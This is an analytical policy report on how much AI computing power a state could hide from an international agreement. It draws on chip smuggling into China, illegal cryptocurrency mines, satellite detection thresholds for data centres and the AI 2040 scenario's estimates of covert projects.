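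The evidence about Megaspeed is mixed. The US government put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2026 and is conducting a criminal investigation, but has not charged it, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Reuters reviewed internal records of $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, but the records do not show any of it reaching China, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. Bloomberg found a rack of 72 Blackwell chips and another Blackwell server at a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive, but could not establish how the rack got there, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. This evidence does little to narrow the range of zero to 50,000 chips.

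Nvidia has changed its position on smuggling. In 2025 the company said there was no evidence of chip diversion, and HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls* reports that it called claims of smuggling "far-fetched". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, once argued that its largest systems were too big to smuggle. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to deny the problem, so its earlier statements were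 not good evidence that few chips had been smuggled. Huang's admission establishes that smuggling happens, but not how many chips are involved.

### Why the national total is not one pool

No single organisation is known to control close to 660,000 smuggled H100e. Dealers described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips, and one broker arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for an electrical appliance maker. The national total combines purchases made at different times by many separate buyers, some of them competitors, whose chips are in different buildings.

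The largest single alleged diversion is the Supermicro case. By Epoch AI's proportions, the $510 million of servers that prosecutors explicitly place in China would hold about 29,000 H100e, and the full $2.5 billion about 141,000. The chips may not all have gone to one user, because prosecutors say a network of brokers passed them on. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators traced servers to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, which denies receiving them.

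Bloomberg found planning documents from Chinese developers for 39 data centres that would use more than 115,000 restricted H100s and H200s, about 80,500 of them at one state-owned site in Xinjiang, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The documents don't show how many of these chips the developers obtained. On this evidence, the largest smuggled pool under one operator is more likely to be in the tens of thousands of H100e than the hundreds of thousands. A government could in principle take over chips from many owners, but it would have to move and reconnect them to form one large cluster.

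Counting smuggled chips may also overstate how useful they are. Nvidia refuses to service smuggled hardware, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well large clusters run without that support. The estimates count chips that arrived, including any that have since failed.

Most of the chips are also not hidden from the Chinese authorities. Developers named restricted chips in planning documents, and a Shanghai bank accepted the rack of 72 Blackwells as security for a loan. The estimates therefore show how many chips can get past an export ban when the receiving country tolerates the trade. They are much weaker evidence of how many chips someone could hide from a government that was looking for them on its own territory.

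### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Epoch AI's estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. ChinaTalk estimates that these amount to about 1.03 million H100e (90% interval: 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than twice its figure for smuggled chips. The exclusion largely explains why Epoch AI puts smuggled chips at a third of China's computing power, while ChinaTalk puts them at only 16%.

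Chinese companies seem able to use the rented chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The chips in a training run exchange most of their data within one data centre, and the customer only has to deliver the training data and collect the finished model. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* describes a Chinese company that did this in Malaysia.

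Renting was widely considered legal until 19 November 2026, when a new US rule took effect. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, at one data centre or at several that share work. The rule also requires licences for many shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

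Companies that already provide more than this must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If they continue without one and the US authorities don't find out, the rented chips become a covert pool too. Much of ChinaTalk's million H100e could become part of that pool without being physically moved.

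The Commerce Department says its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. If that is right, the computing power China had obtained in breach of US rules by the end of 2025 could be more than double the estimates of smuggling. That claim can be challenged because the department had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover computing power provided as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also points out that the department had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

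The rule should make rented chips easier to count, since suppliers must now ask data centres who their customers are and who owns them. It could either reduce or increase smuggling. Requiring licences for shipments to Southeast Asia may leave fewer chips for smugglers to divert, but Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips have more reason to buy from smugglers, as happened when the H20 became unavailable in 2025.

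## What do illegal cryptocurrency mines show about hiding power-hungry hardware?

Several governments have spent years searching their own territory for illegal cryptocurrency mines, so these mines are better evidence than smuggled chips of how much banned hardware can keep running while officials look for it. The mines are rooms or buildings full of machines that the miners own, unlike mining malware, which runs on other people's computers. Most of the machines can only mine Bitcoin and could not run an AI model, but like AI chips, they draw a lot of power around the clock.

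Miners measure speed by hashrate, the number of attempts at the puzzle per second. An exahash per second (EH/s) is 10^18 attempts per second, and all Bitcoin miners together ran at about 940 EH/s in mid-2026.

### China after the 2021 ban

China had 69.3% of the world's Bitcoin mining in early 2020, according to University of Cambridge estimates that Fortune (2021) reported. The government banned mining in June 2021, and the university's figures for China fell to about zero in July and August. *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world’s #1 Bitcoin miner* (Mathis, 2021) reported that the crackdown had "effectively eliminated" mining there. But the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) put China's share at 22.29% in September 2021 and 21.11% in January 2022.

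Anyone can estimate the total hashrate from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, but that doesn't reveal where the miners are. The Cambridge centre divided the total among countries using location data from a few large mining pools, which see the internet address each miner connects from. That address may be in a different country from the machines. The data put Germany's share of world mining at 3.06% and Ireland's at 1.97%, although the centre knew of no significant mining in either country.

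The centre doubts that Chinese mining stopped and restarted, because miners could hardly have found or built enough hidden sites in a month. It thinks many of them kept running and appeared to be abroad until they felt safer. Its figures support this, since the world's hashrate grew by only about 16 EH/s between August and September, while China's measured hashrate rose from zero to 30.47 EH/s. Even if all the growth took place in China, nearly half of China's increase must have come from machines that the August data placed elsewhere, unless miners in other countries switched off a similar amount of computing power that month.

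The ban still stopped many Chinese machines. The worldwide hash rate, which doesn't depend on location data, fell from more than 190 EH/s to 57 EH/s by late June 2021.

The latest estimate, in Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), is that China had 12.2% of world mining in mid-2026, or about 115 EH/s. Its share was down from 14.05% in late 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025), but its hashrate was nearly three times what Cambridge measured in January 2022. The 2025 and 2026 figures both come from Luxor, a mining services company that combines pool data with machine sales and software use. Blockhead's *China reclaims position as major bitcoin mining hub despite 2021 ban* (2025) reports that the analytics firm CryptoQuant put the share at 15 to 20% in 2025. It also reports that Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and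 30.3% in 2024, an increase that misleading internet addresses could not explain.

Estimates of a crackdown's effect are also unreliable. In December 2025 an industry executive said that inspections in the Xinjiang region had shut down at least 400,000 machines and cut the world's hashrate by 100 EH/s, or about 8%, in a day. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) quoted an anonymous industry source who gave a similar figure, but TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) put the loss at only about 20 EH/s. A one-day fall of 8% is weak evidence because miners complete about 144 blocks of Bitcoin transactions a day, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 8%.

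### Malaysia

Malaysia doesn't ban mining, but many miners there steal their electricity. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 premises doing so between 2020 and August 2025 and put its losses at 4.57 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion), as Eng reported in *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*. The utility uses smart meters and keeps a database of suspected premises and their owners or tenants, according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). Police, energy regulators and anti-corruption officials carry out joint raids, DW reports.

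The raids have not ended the theft. In May 2026 a deputy minister estimated that it still cost 700 million ringgit a year, according to Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining Power Theft Costs Nation RM700 Mln A Year* (2026). That is slightly below the average of about 800 million a year from 2020 to August 2025.

None of these reports gives the power drawn, but it can be estimated from the money lost. At an assumed price of 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, 700 million ringgit buys about 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours, or a constant 180 megawatts for a year. This is consistent with Philpot's figure of about 6 EH/s for all mining in Malaysia. Judging by Harper's figures, new machines need about 13 megawatts per EH/s. Machines a few years old need about 34, so 6 EH/s would take between 80 and 200 megawatts.

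### Iran

Iran licenses some mines, but most miners operate without a licence because subsidised electricity makes mining very profitable. Fortune reported in 2021 that 85% of mining was unlicensed and that the 50 licensed centres used 209 megawatts. If the 85% is a share of power use, unlicensed miners were using about 1,200 megawatts.

Later official estimates are higher and vary widely. The head of Tehran's electricity distributor counted 427,000 active machines using more than 1,400 megawatts, according to WANA's *Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining*. In July 2025, an official at Tavanir, the state power company, put mining's power use at nearly 2,000 megawatts, about 5% of national consumption, Iran International reported. In 2026, a member of parliament cited 3,750 megawatts and more than 13,000 illegal mines. Tabnak's *رمزارزها، برق ایران را استخراج میکنند؟*, an Iranian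 news analysis, points out that the 13,000 could be mines now running or all the mines ever found.

Tavanir also cites a 2,400-megawatt fall in electricity demand during an internet outage in the 2025 conflict with Israel. It attributed the whole fall to more than 900,000 illegal mining machines going offline. But war also closes offices and factories, so mining probably accounts for only part of the fall.

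The official figures are hard to reconcile with Iran's measured hashrate. Tavanir estimates that more than 500,000 illegal machines are still running and that each uses 2,650 kilowatt-hours a month, according to ILNA's *برنامه برای شناسایی بیش از ۵۰۰ هزار ماینر غیرمجاز*. That is a constant 3.6 kilowatts each, or 1,800 megawatts in total. A machine with that draw usually makes about 100 trillion attempts per second, so 500,000 of them would produce 50 EH/s, more than 5% of the world total. Philpot puts Iran at about 2 EH/s, down from roughly 9 before the American and Israeli strikes of February 2026. Even if all the machines dated from 2016 and needed 100 megawatts per EH/s, 9 EH/s would take only 900 megawatts, half of that 1,800.

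Either side could be wrong. Officials who have to explain blackouts have a reason to blame illegal miners. Hashrate estimates may miss Iranian miners who appear to be abroad, as Chinese miners did in 2021. The Cambridge series also shows Iran's share of world mining falling from 3.11% in August 2021 to 0.12% five months later.

Seizures suggest that the hashrate estimates for 2025 were too low. Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* reports that authorities seized more than 240,000 machines, with a combined draw of about 800 megawatts, in the three years to March 2025. Tabnak reports that they found another 267,000 in the Iranian year that ended in March 2026. At the same draw per machine, those would have used almost 900 megawatts, about three times the power required to produce 9 EH/s with machines a few years old, though some may have been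 older, idle or broken.

The sharp fall in 2026 looks more real. Authorities found about 22,000 machines a month in the year to March 2026, but about 3,000 a month in the four months before the member of parliament spoke. The war may have disrupted the search as well as the mining. Officials didn't regard the problem as solved. Combs (2026) reported in *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* that they were still warning of the strain on the grid and offering rewards for tips in June.

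Tavanir finds mines by analysing grid data, with help from intelligence agencies and the public. According to ILNA, Tavanir considers public tips one of the most effective methods and pays informants for each machine found. If Tavanir's estimate of 500,000 remaining machines is right, the 267,000 found in a year were about a third of the total. This figure is close to the 25% detection rate Epoch AI assumes for smuggled chips, but it covers machines rather than chips and depends on Tavanir's guess about how many it missed.

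### From megawatts to H100s

Tavanir's estimate of 2,000 megawatts is enough power for about two million H100s, at about one kilowatt each. That is three times Epoch AI's median estimate of the H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and more than the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest data centre. The table converts the other estimates to H100s in the same way, using 13 to 34 megawatts per EH/s where only the hashrate is available.

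| Estimate of mining | Power (MW) | H100s the power would run |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, Tehran distributor | 1,400 | 1.4 million |
| Iran, Tavanir, July 2025 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| Iran, member of parliament, 2026 | 3,750 | 3.75 million |
| Iran, from 2 EH/s, mid-2026 | 26–68 | 26,000–68,000 |
| China, from 115 EH/s, mid-2026 | 1,500–3,900 | 1.5–3.9 million |
| Malaysia, from money lost, 2026 | 180 | 180,000 |

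The Chinese figure is probably the most informative, because machine sales support it and the ban covers all mining. It suggests that well over a gigawatt of banned hardware can run for years in a country with a capable government. But the power is spread over many sites, and officials know about some of them.

Most of the known mines are small. The 104 mines found in Tehran Province had 1,465 machines and drew 3.4 megawatts, according to WANA, so the average mine used as much power as 32 H100s. The member of parliament's figures imply an average of about 290 kilowatts per mine across Iran. A site of that size could power nearly enough H100s to train a model with 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use 10^24 FLOP. The site would be much too small to train a leading model. Undiscovered mines may be larger or smaller.

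### How far the comparison goes

A miner can divide machines among thousands of sites with almost no loss of performance, because each machine works alone and exchanges only short messages with its mining pool. Training an AI model depends on fast links between chips, so two million H100s split among sites of 30 to 300 chips each could not train a model as one data centre would, though they could run many copies of a trained model.

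Mining also tolerates interruption, which suits places with frequent blackouts. A machine that loses power loses a moment's work and resumes when the power returns. But in an AI training run, one failed site can hold up all the others, and operators have to go back to the last saved version of the model. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, told Philpot that mines can shut down instantly when electricity is short, which AI data centres cannot yet do.

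A larger difference is how much electricity costs relative to the hardware. Suppose a mining machine costs $1,500, an H100 costs $25,000 and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The mining machine would use about $3,200 of electricity a year, about twice its price, while the H100 would use about $900, less than 4% of its price. Cheap or stolen electricity can therefore determine whether a mine makes money, but it matters little to someone who can afford AI chips. Malaysia's utility finds mines largely because they steal power, which an AI site would have much less reason to do. But the AI hardware would be far harder to buy. At these prices, Iran's 500,000 mining machines would cost about $750 million, spread among thousands of owners, while the 1.8 million H100s that would use the same power would cost $45 billion.

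AI chips are also easier to trace than mining machines. According to Unlock Blockchain, Canaan points out that Chinese law permits companies to make and sell mining machines, even though China bans mining. A Chinese miner can therefore buy the hardware openly and has to hide only its use. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips and that only three firms make the fast memory those chips need. Smugglers have still moved several hundred thousand AI chips, but that is well below the number of H100s that China's illegal mines could power.

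The public also knows more about illegal mines as a group than it would about hidden AI sites. Miners have to submit their results to a public network to get paid, so analysts can measure the world's total hashrate and notice when it falls. An AI model can train without sending anything outside the building, so a hidden AI site would not show up in any public total.

Finally, officials may tolerate a mine because it brings in money and threatens nobody. Patrick Gruhn, head of the trading company Perpetuals.com, attributes the revival of mining in China partly to regional economic incentives that make policy more flexible, according to Blockhead. Penalties in Iran were purely financial until recently. *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026), from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, reports that Iran's parliament approved tougher ones in December 2026. First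 offenders would still face only fines, confiscation and a power cut of three to six months, but repeat offenders could go to prison, according to IBENA's *جریمههای سنگین در انتظار استخراجکنندگان غیرمجاز رمزارز*. A company or criminal group running a banned AI project could expect a much more determined search, so the survival of illegal mines probably overstates its chances of staying hidden.

The comparison may instead understate what a state breaking an agreement could hide. In Iran and Malaysia, the utilities and police look for the mines, but a government hiding its own data centre could order them to help. Venezuela shows that a ban can apply differently to the state. It reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet most of its mining is state-run, and Philpot estimates that its hashrate rose by about 20% in one quarter.

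## How large an AI data centre could stay hidden?

A state that breaks an AI agreement controls the police and utilities that would normally investigate a suspicious building, so its rivals have to work mostly from outside. They can use records of where chips went to estimate the most hardware that could be missing, and satellite images and other physical signs to estimate the most that could be in one place.

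### Chips without a known owner

Epoch AI had identified the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e shipped by late 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to others. They expect about a million, or 5% of the total, to remain unaccounted for after further work.

Finding out who owns a chip is much easier than finding out where it is. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres found the buildings that hold about 15% of the stock, or 3 million H100e. For well over 12 million H100e, Epoch knew the owner but not the building. Epoch looked only for the largest sites, so a broader search would have found more.

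An earlier survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), had a similar gap. It used public data to list more than 500 systems, each of which, when it began operating, had at least 1% of the speed of the world's leading AI supercomputer. It estimated that the list covered 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Companies have little reason to publish details of every site, so this low coverage doesn't imply that most of the world's AI computing was secret.

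Epoch AI has trouble finding data centres even in the United States. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, it explains that some are so obscure that no news story, rumour or database mentions them, and that sites under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of AI computing power. A 100-megawatt site could run about 100,000 H100s. A legitimate data centre of that size can therefore be missing from public lists even if no one tried to hide it.

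The production total also includes chips that have failed or been retired, which makes the untraced remainder look larger than it is. Smuggled chips make up another part of the remainder. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e equals two-thirds of Koopmanschap and Barten's million, although the Chinese authorities know about many of the smuggled chips.

The accounts can also understate the problem. A government that wanted a secret data centre could take chips from a company whose purchases are all on record, and Epoch AI would still count those chips as traced. The figure of one million is therefore an upper bound on hidden chips only if the known owners still have all of theirs, which inspectors would have to check in person.

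These figures are about a year old. If 22% of the roughly 50 million H100e expected by the end of 2026 still lack a named owner, that would be 11 million H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten's 5% would be 2.5 million. Both shares may have changed, since they depend on how much of the new hardware went to a few large, well-documented buyers. But unless record-keeping has improved a great deal, the number of chips that nobody can account for has probably more than doubled.

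### What observers can see from outside

Nearly all the power a data centre uses turns into heat, so it needs cooling equipment in proportion to its computing power. This equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how distinctive the cooling equipment is at data centres of different sizes. The table combines their account with Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim's (2023) estimates of how many data centres of all kinds exist.

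| Size of site (H100e) | Power | Visible from above | Data centres of at least this power worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large industrial site | no estimate |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Far more cooling than a building of its size normally has | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000–30,000 |

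The sharpest change in how easily a data centre can be hidden comes between 10,000 and 1,000 H100e. At 10,000 H100e (10 megawatts), the computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they use a kind of cooling equipment found mostly on much larger buildings. In America, 43% of commercial buildings over 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At 1,000 H100e (one megawatt), the cooling equipment is no longer unusual for the size of the building. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling looks like the air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings.

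Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data centre in Nebraska with about 199,000 H100e, 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and a capital cost of $9 billion. A hidden site of 100,000 H100e would be about half that size and, at the same cost per H100e, would cost about $4.5 billion to build. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a site would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out that it could be done.

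The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more cautious about small sites. It focuses on data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings or city centres and lack clear visual signs. That threshold is five to ten times Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 megawatts. The two thresholds are compatible if one distinguishes recognising a data centre from finding it. An analyst may well recognise a 10-megawatt data centre in a good image, but somebody first has to find the site among all the other buildings in the country.

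Suppose inspectors search a country with a million commercial buildings, one of which is a secret data centre. If their method wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings, they get 10,000 false alarms and at most one real site. Reducing the error to 0.1% still leaves 1,000 false alarms. Inspectors could check that many buildings if the country let them in, but a rival with only satellite images would struggle to narrow the list. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend using satellites as a first filter, followed by other kinds of evidence.

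Electricity records could help narrow the list, because AI chips draw a steady load day and night while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, factories and large hospitals also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. An AI site drawing 0.1 megawatts would be one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

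Any country with satellites can photograph another country's territory, but it needs permission to fly aircraft there and the utility's help to read electricity records. A government hiding its own data centre could refuse both but could not easily stop the satellite photography, so the estimates for satellites matter most in this case.

None of these images shows the chips. Heim and Pilz pointed out in 2024 that even when a site is known, outsiders struggle to tell how many chips it has, what type they are, or how heavily they are used. The Federation of American Scientists accepts this but argues that the visible equipment is enough for a broad estimate of capacity.

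More efficient chips will also make a given amount of computing power harder to see. Google Omaha now needs about 1.2 kilowatts for each H100e. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have 904,000 H100e and 395 megawatts of power, or 0.44 kilowatts for each H100e. At that rate, 10 megawatts would run about 23,000 H100e, compared with about 8,400 now. If satellites can still recognise 10-megawatt sites in 2028 but nothing smaller, the largest site they could miss will have nearly three times as much computing power as today.

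### How good is the evidence for the 10-megawatt limit?

Koopmanschap and Barten rely largely on a test by Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote METR's analysis of rogue replication. In 2025 he built a classifier, a program that judges whether a satellite image shows a data centre. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the test but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

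Four sites are too few to show that small data centres cannot be detected. A classifier that recognised half of all small data centres would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. At 95% confidence, missing all four rules out only detection rates above about 53%. One of the four was a small university cluster, which may have shared a building with offices and laboratories.

The largest site that the classifier missed was 3.2 megawatts, and the test included no sites between that and 10 megawatts. Recognition could therefore start to fail anywhere in that range, which corresponds to roughly 3,200 to 10,000 H100e.

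Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many sites the perfect score above 10 megawatts is based on, so it is hard to judge how much the score proves. A perfect score on 20 large sites would be compatible with missing up to 14% of such sites in general, and a perfect score on ten with missing up to 26%. More importantly, these data centres were already known and their builders had no reason to hide them, so the score is weak evidence about whether a state that wanted to hide one could do so.

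The classifier's four failures and the independent reasoning about cooling both support a limit of around 10 megawatts. But this figure is a rough guide to what one public method can detect among ordinary sites. Intelligence agencies may find smaller data centres because they have better images and other sources, and a determined state may hide larger ones.

### The hidden project in *AI 2040*

The most detailed attempt to estimate all the computing power a state could hide, rather than the capacity of a single site, comes from the AI Futures Project, the American non-profit that wrote *AI 2027*. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. The scenario is a recommendation to governments rather than a forecast. A supplement on covert projects estimates how much computing power China could keep out of the agreement.

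In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, outlines how inspectors would find existing AI chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander reports that these methods together would locate 98.5% of existing chips.

In the scenario described in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e first declare their holdings. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100e. They still cannot trace where about 1% of all computing power sold went, mainly because smugglers kept no record of their customers and because some chips are no longer in use. Satellite images then reveal data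 centres containing half of this. To find the remaining 0.5%, both governments offer money and legal immunity to anyone who comes forward.

In the scenario, inspectors reduce the untraced share of the world's stock to 1% within a year, which is far better than anyone has achieved so far. Epoch AI could not name an owner for 22%. The inspectors have advantages that Epoch AI lacks, since both governments admit each other's inspectors and order companies to disclose their records. Growth in the world's stock also makes the chips already smuggled a smaller share of it. The scenario assumes a stock of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, of which the 660,000 chips in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate would be only 0.3%. The chips smuggled up to 2025 would therefore fit within the untraced 1%, but the total smuggled by 2029 would fit only if smuggling grew much more slowly than legal sales.

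The supplement's own estimate is that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, according to a passage that a reader quotes beneath the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research. The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both the diversion and the American search are competent. The range is an 80% interval, so the supplement allows a one in ten chance that the share would be higher. Even without unambiguous evidence, American officials might strongly suspect a violation.

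The same reader gives the supplement's median as 1.5 million H100e, and one of the scenario's authors replies that this figure does not account for detection. The scenario's hidden project, however, has only about 500,000 H100e. The table shows all these figures on the same scale.

| Figure | What it measures | Share of world stock | H100e, if the stock is 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplement, 80% interval | What China could divert without unambiguous evidence | 0.1–1.4% | 200,000–2.8 million |
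| Supplement, median | What China could divert, before detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Scenario, hidden project | What the project has in the story | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Scenario, sales records | Computing power sold with no known destination | 1% | 2 million |
| Scenario, after satellite search | The part of it still missing | 0.5% | 1 million |
| Alexander | Chips that inspectors fail to locate | 1.5% | 3 million |

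The figures of 1.5 million and 500,000 H100e are compatible. The first is an estimate of how much a competent effort could take, and the second is the amount one fictional project was given, towards the low end of the estimated range. A project that diverted 1.5 million H100e and then lost two-thirds of them to inspectors and informants would also end up with 500,000.

Alexander's 1.5% is slightly above the top of the supplement's range. He writes that the United States could be confident of locating at least 98.5% of chips, so 1.5% makes more sense as an upper limit than as a best estimate. It would be about 3 million H100e if applied to the world's chips, and should not be confused with the median of 1.5 million H100e. Alexander applies the 98.5% to the world's chips in one place and to China's in another. If China still had about a tenth of the world's stock in 2029, as Epoch AI estimates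 it did at the end of 2025, 1.5% of its chips would be only about 300,000 H100e.

The size of the world's stock is uncertain too. The rule for declarations treats 2,800 H100e as 0.001% of the stock, which implies a total of 280 million H100e rather than 200 million, probably because the rule applies later in the scenario. With the larger total, H100e figures calculated from percentages would be 40% higher.

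All of these amounts are much too large for one inconspicuous building. At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Google Omaha in 2028, 500,000 H100e would draw about 220 megawatts and 1.5 million would draw about 660. To keep each site below 10 megawatts, China would have to divide the chips among at least 22 sites for the smaller amount or 66 for the larger. If China has a tenth of the world's stock, the median also implies that its declarations omit about one in 13 of its chips. Many companies would have to give up hardware or falsify their records, and each would have employees who knew about it.

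The team is far from certain about its analysis. Its members report having different intuitions about covert projects and write that further work could significantly improve the analysis. Nobody has ever carried out such a search, so 98.5% is not a measured success rate.

### Would somebody talk?

A large secret project needs many people, who don't show up in chip records or satellite images. One reader commenting on *AI 2040* put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70%. The reader was considering a stricter agreement, in which the great powers have destroyed their most advanced chip factories, and expected the project to be bombed once discovered. The figure is a personal judgement, but *AI 2040* also predicts, with high confidence, that no covert project would remain by 2040 in its scenario, because of new technology such as lie detectors. Even without that technology,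 it considers it very likely, though with less confidence, that inspectors would detect a project of 500,000 H100e.

If a state has a 70% chance of being discovered and losing its secret project, 1.5 million H100e is a poor guide to how much secret computing power it would end up with. The median would be zero. The average would be 450,000 H100e, but that combines a 70% chance of nothing with a 30% chance of 1.5 million. Treaty negotiators would care more about the 30% chance that the project stays hidden.

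*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes combining six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each layer independently had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would expose it.

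That calculation applies to violations in declared data centres, where inspectors can enter and devices are meant to detect forbidden work. Inspectors can't attach a device to a chip they haven't found, so a secret site mainly has to evade the three layers that depend on people. If each had a 30% chance of exposing the site, together they would have a 66% chance. The real figure could be lower, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens all three at once. Baker and colleagues also list satellites, aircraft and intercepted communications as ways to find undeclared sites, which would raise the figure.

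Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, and they list an even wider range of detection methods. For instance, they would monitor power use and keep track of where AI researchers work. If a group of leading researchers stopped publishing and had no visible employer, that could be a sign of a secret project even if nobody had noticed the building.

Scher and Thiergart's limit of 5,000 chips is close to Koopmanschap and Barten's 10,000 H100e, but Scher and Thiergart make the stronger claim. They think a state would probably succeed in hiding a data centre of that size, while Koopmanschap and Barten say only that nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Scher and Thiergart also count chips, so the computing power within their limit grows as chips get faster. A cluster of 5,000 B200s, for example, has about 12,500 H100e.

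With B200s, the scenario's 500,000 H100e would fill 40 such clusters, and the supplement's median would fill 120. To have an even chance of keeping them all secret, a state would need to keep each site's chance of discovery below 1.7% with 40 sites, or below 0.6% with 120, assuming that discoveries are independent. If one informant knew about every site, the number of sites would hardly matter, because a single leak could expose them all.

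A project of this size is therefore probably more likely to be exposed through the people involved than by satellites. That risk is much lower for a single site of a few thousand chips, which needs fewer employees and suppliers and leaves fewer records.

### Could a smaller project be enough?

The opposite objection is that a state might need far fewer than 500,000 H100e. Another reader of *AI 2040* expects researchers to find ways to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case limits on large data centres would not prevent it. The reader who quoted the supplement makes a similar argument from the human brain. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of one H100, then 1.5 million H100e would match the processing power of 1.5 million brains. This comparison is weak, because published estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands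 and nobody knows how to write software that does what a brain does.

The AI Futures Project replies that the size of a secret project matters mainly relative to that of legal ones. Its best guess is that AI researchers with a tenth of the computing power would take six times as long to get from automated AI research to vastly more capable systems, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. In the scenario, if there were no deal, about 100 million H100e would be used for AI research, 200 times what the hidden project has.

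If every further tenfold cut slowed progress by the same factor, the hidden project would take about 60 times as long (range 18 to 120). The authors expect the process to take about a year in an unrestricted race, so the project would need about 60 years. With 1.5 million H100e, it would need about 26 years (range 10 to 44). Alexander reports that, by the authors' own calculation, a secret project would need a little over a decade or more before it could provide a decisive advantage. The estimates that assume a constant slowdown factor are probably too long, since they don't account for better methods the project could copy from legal research.

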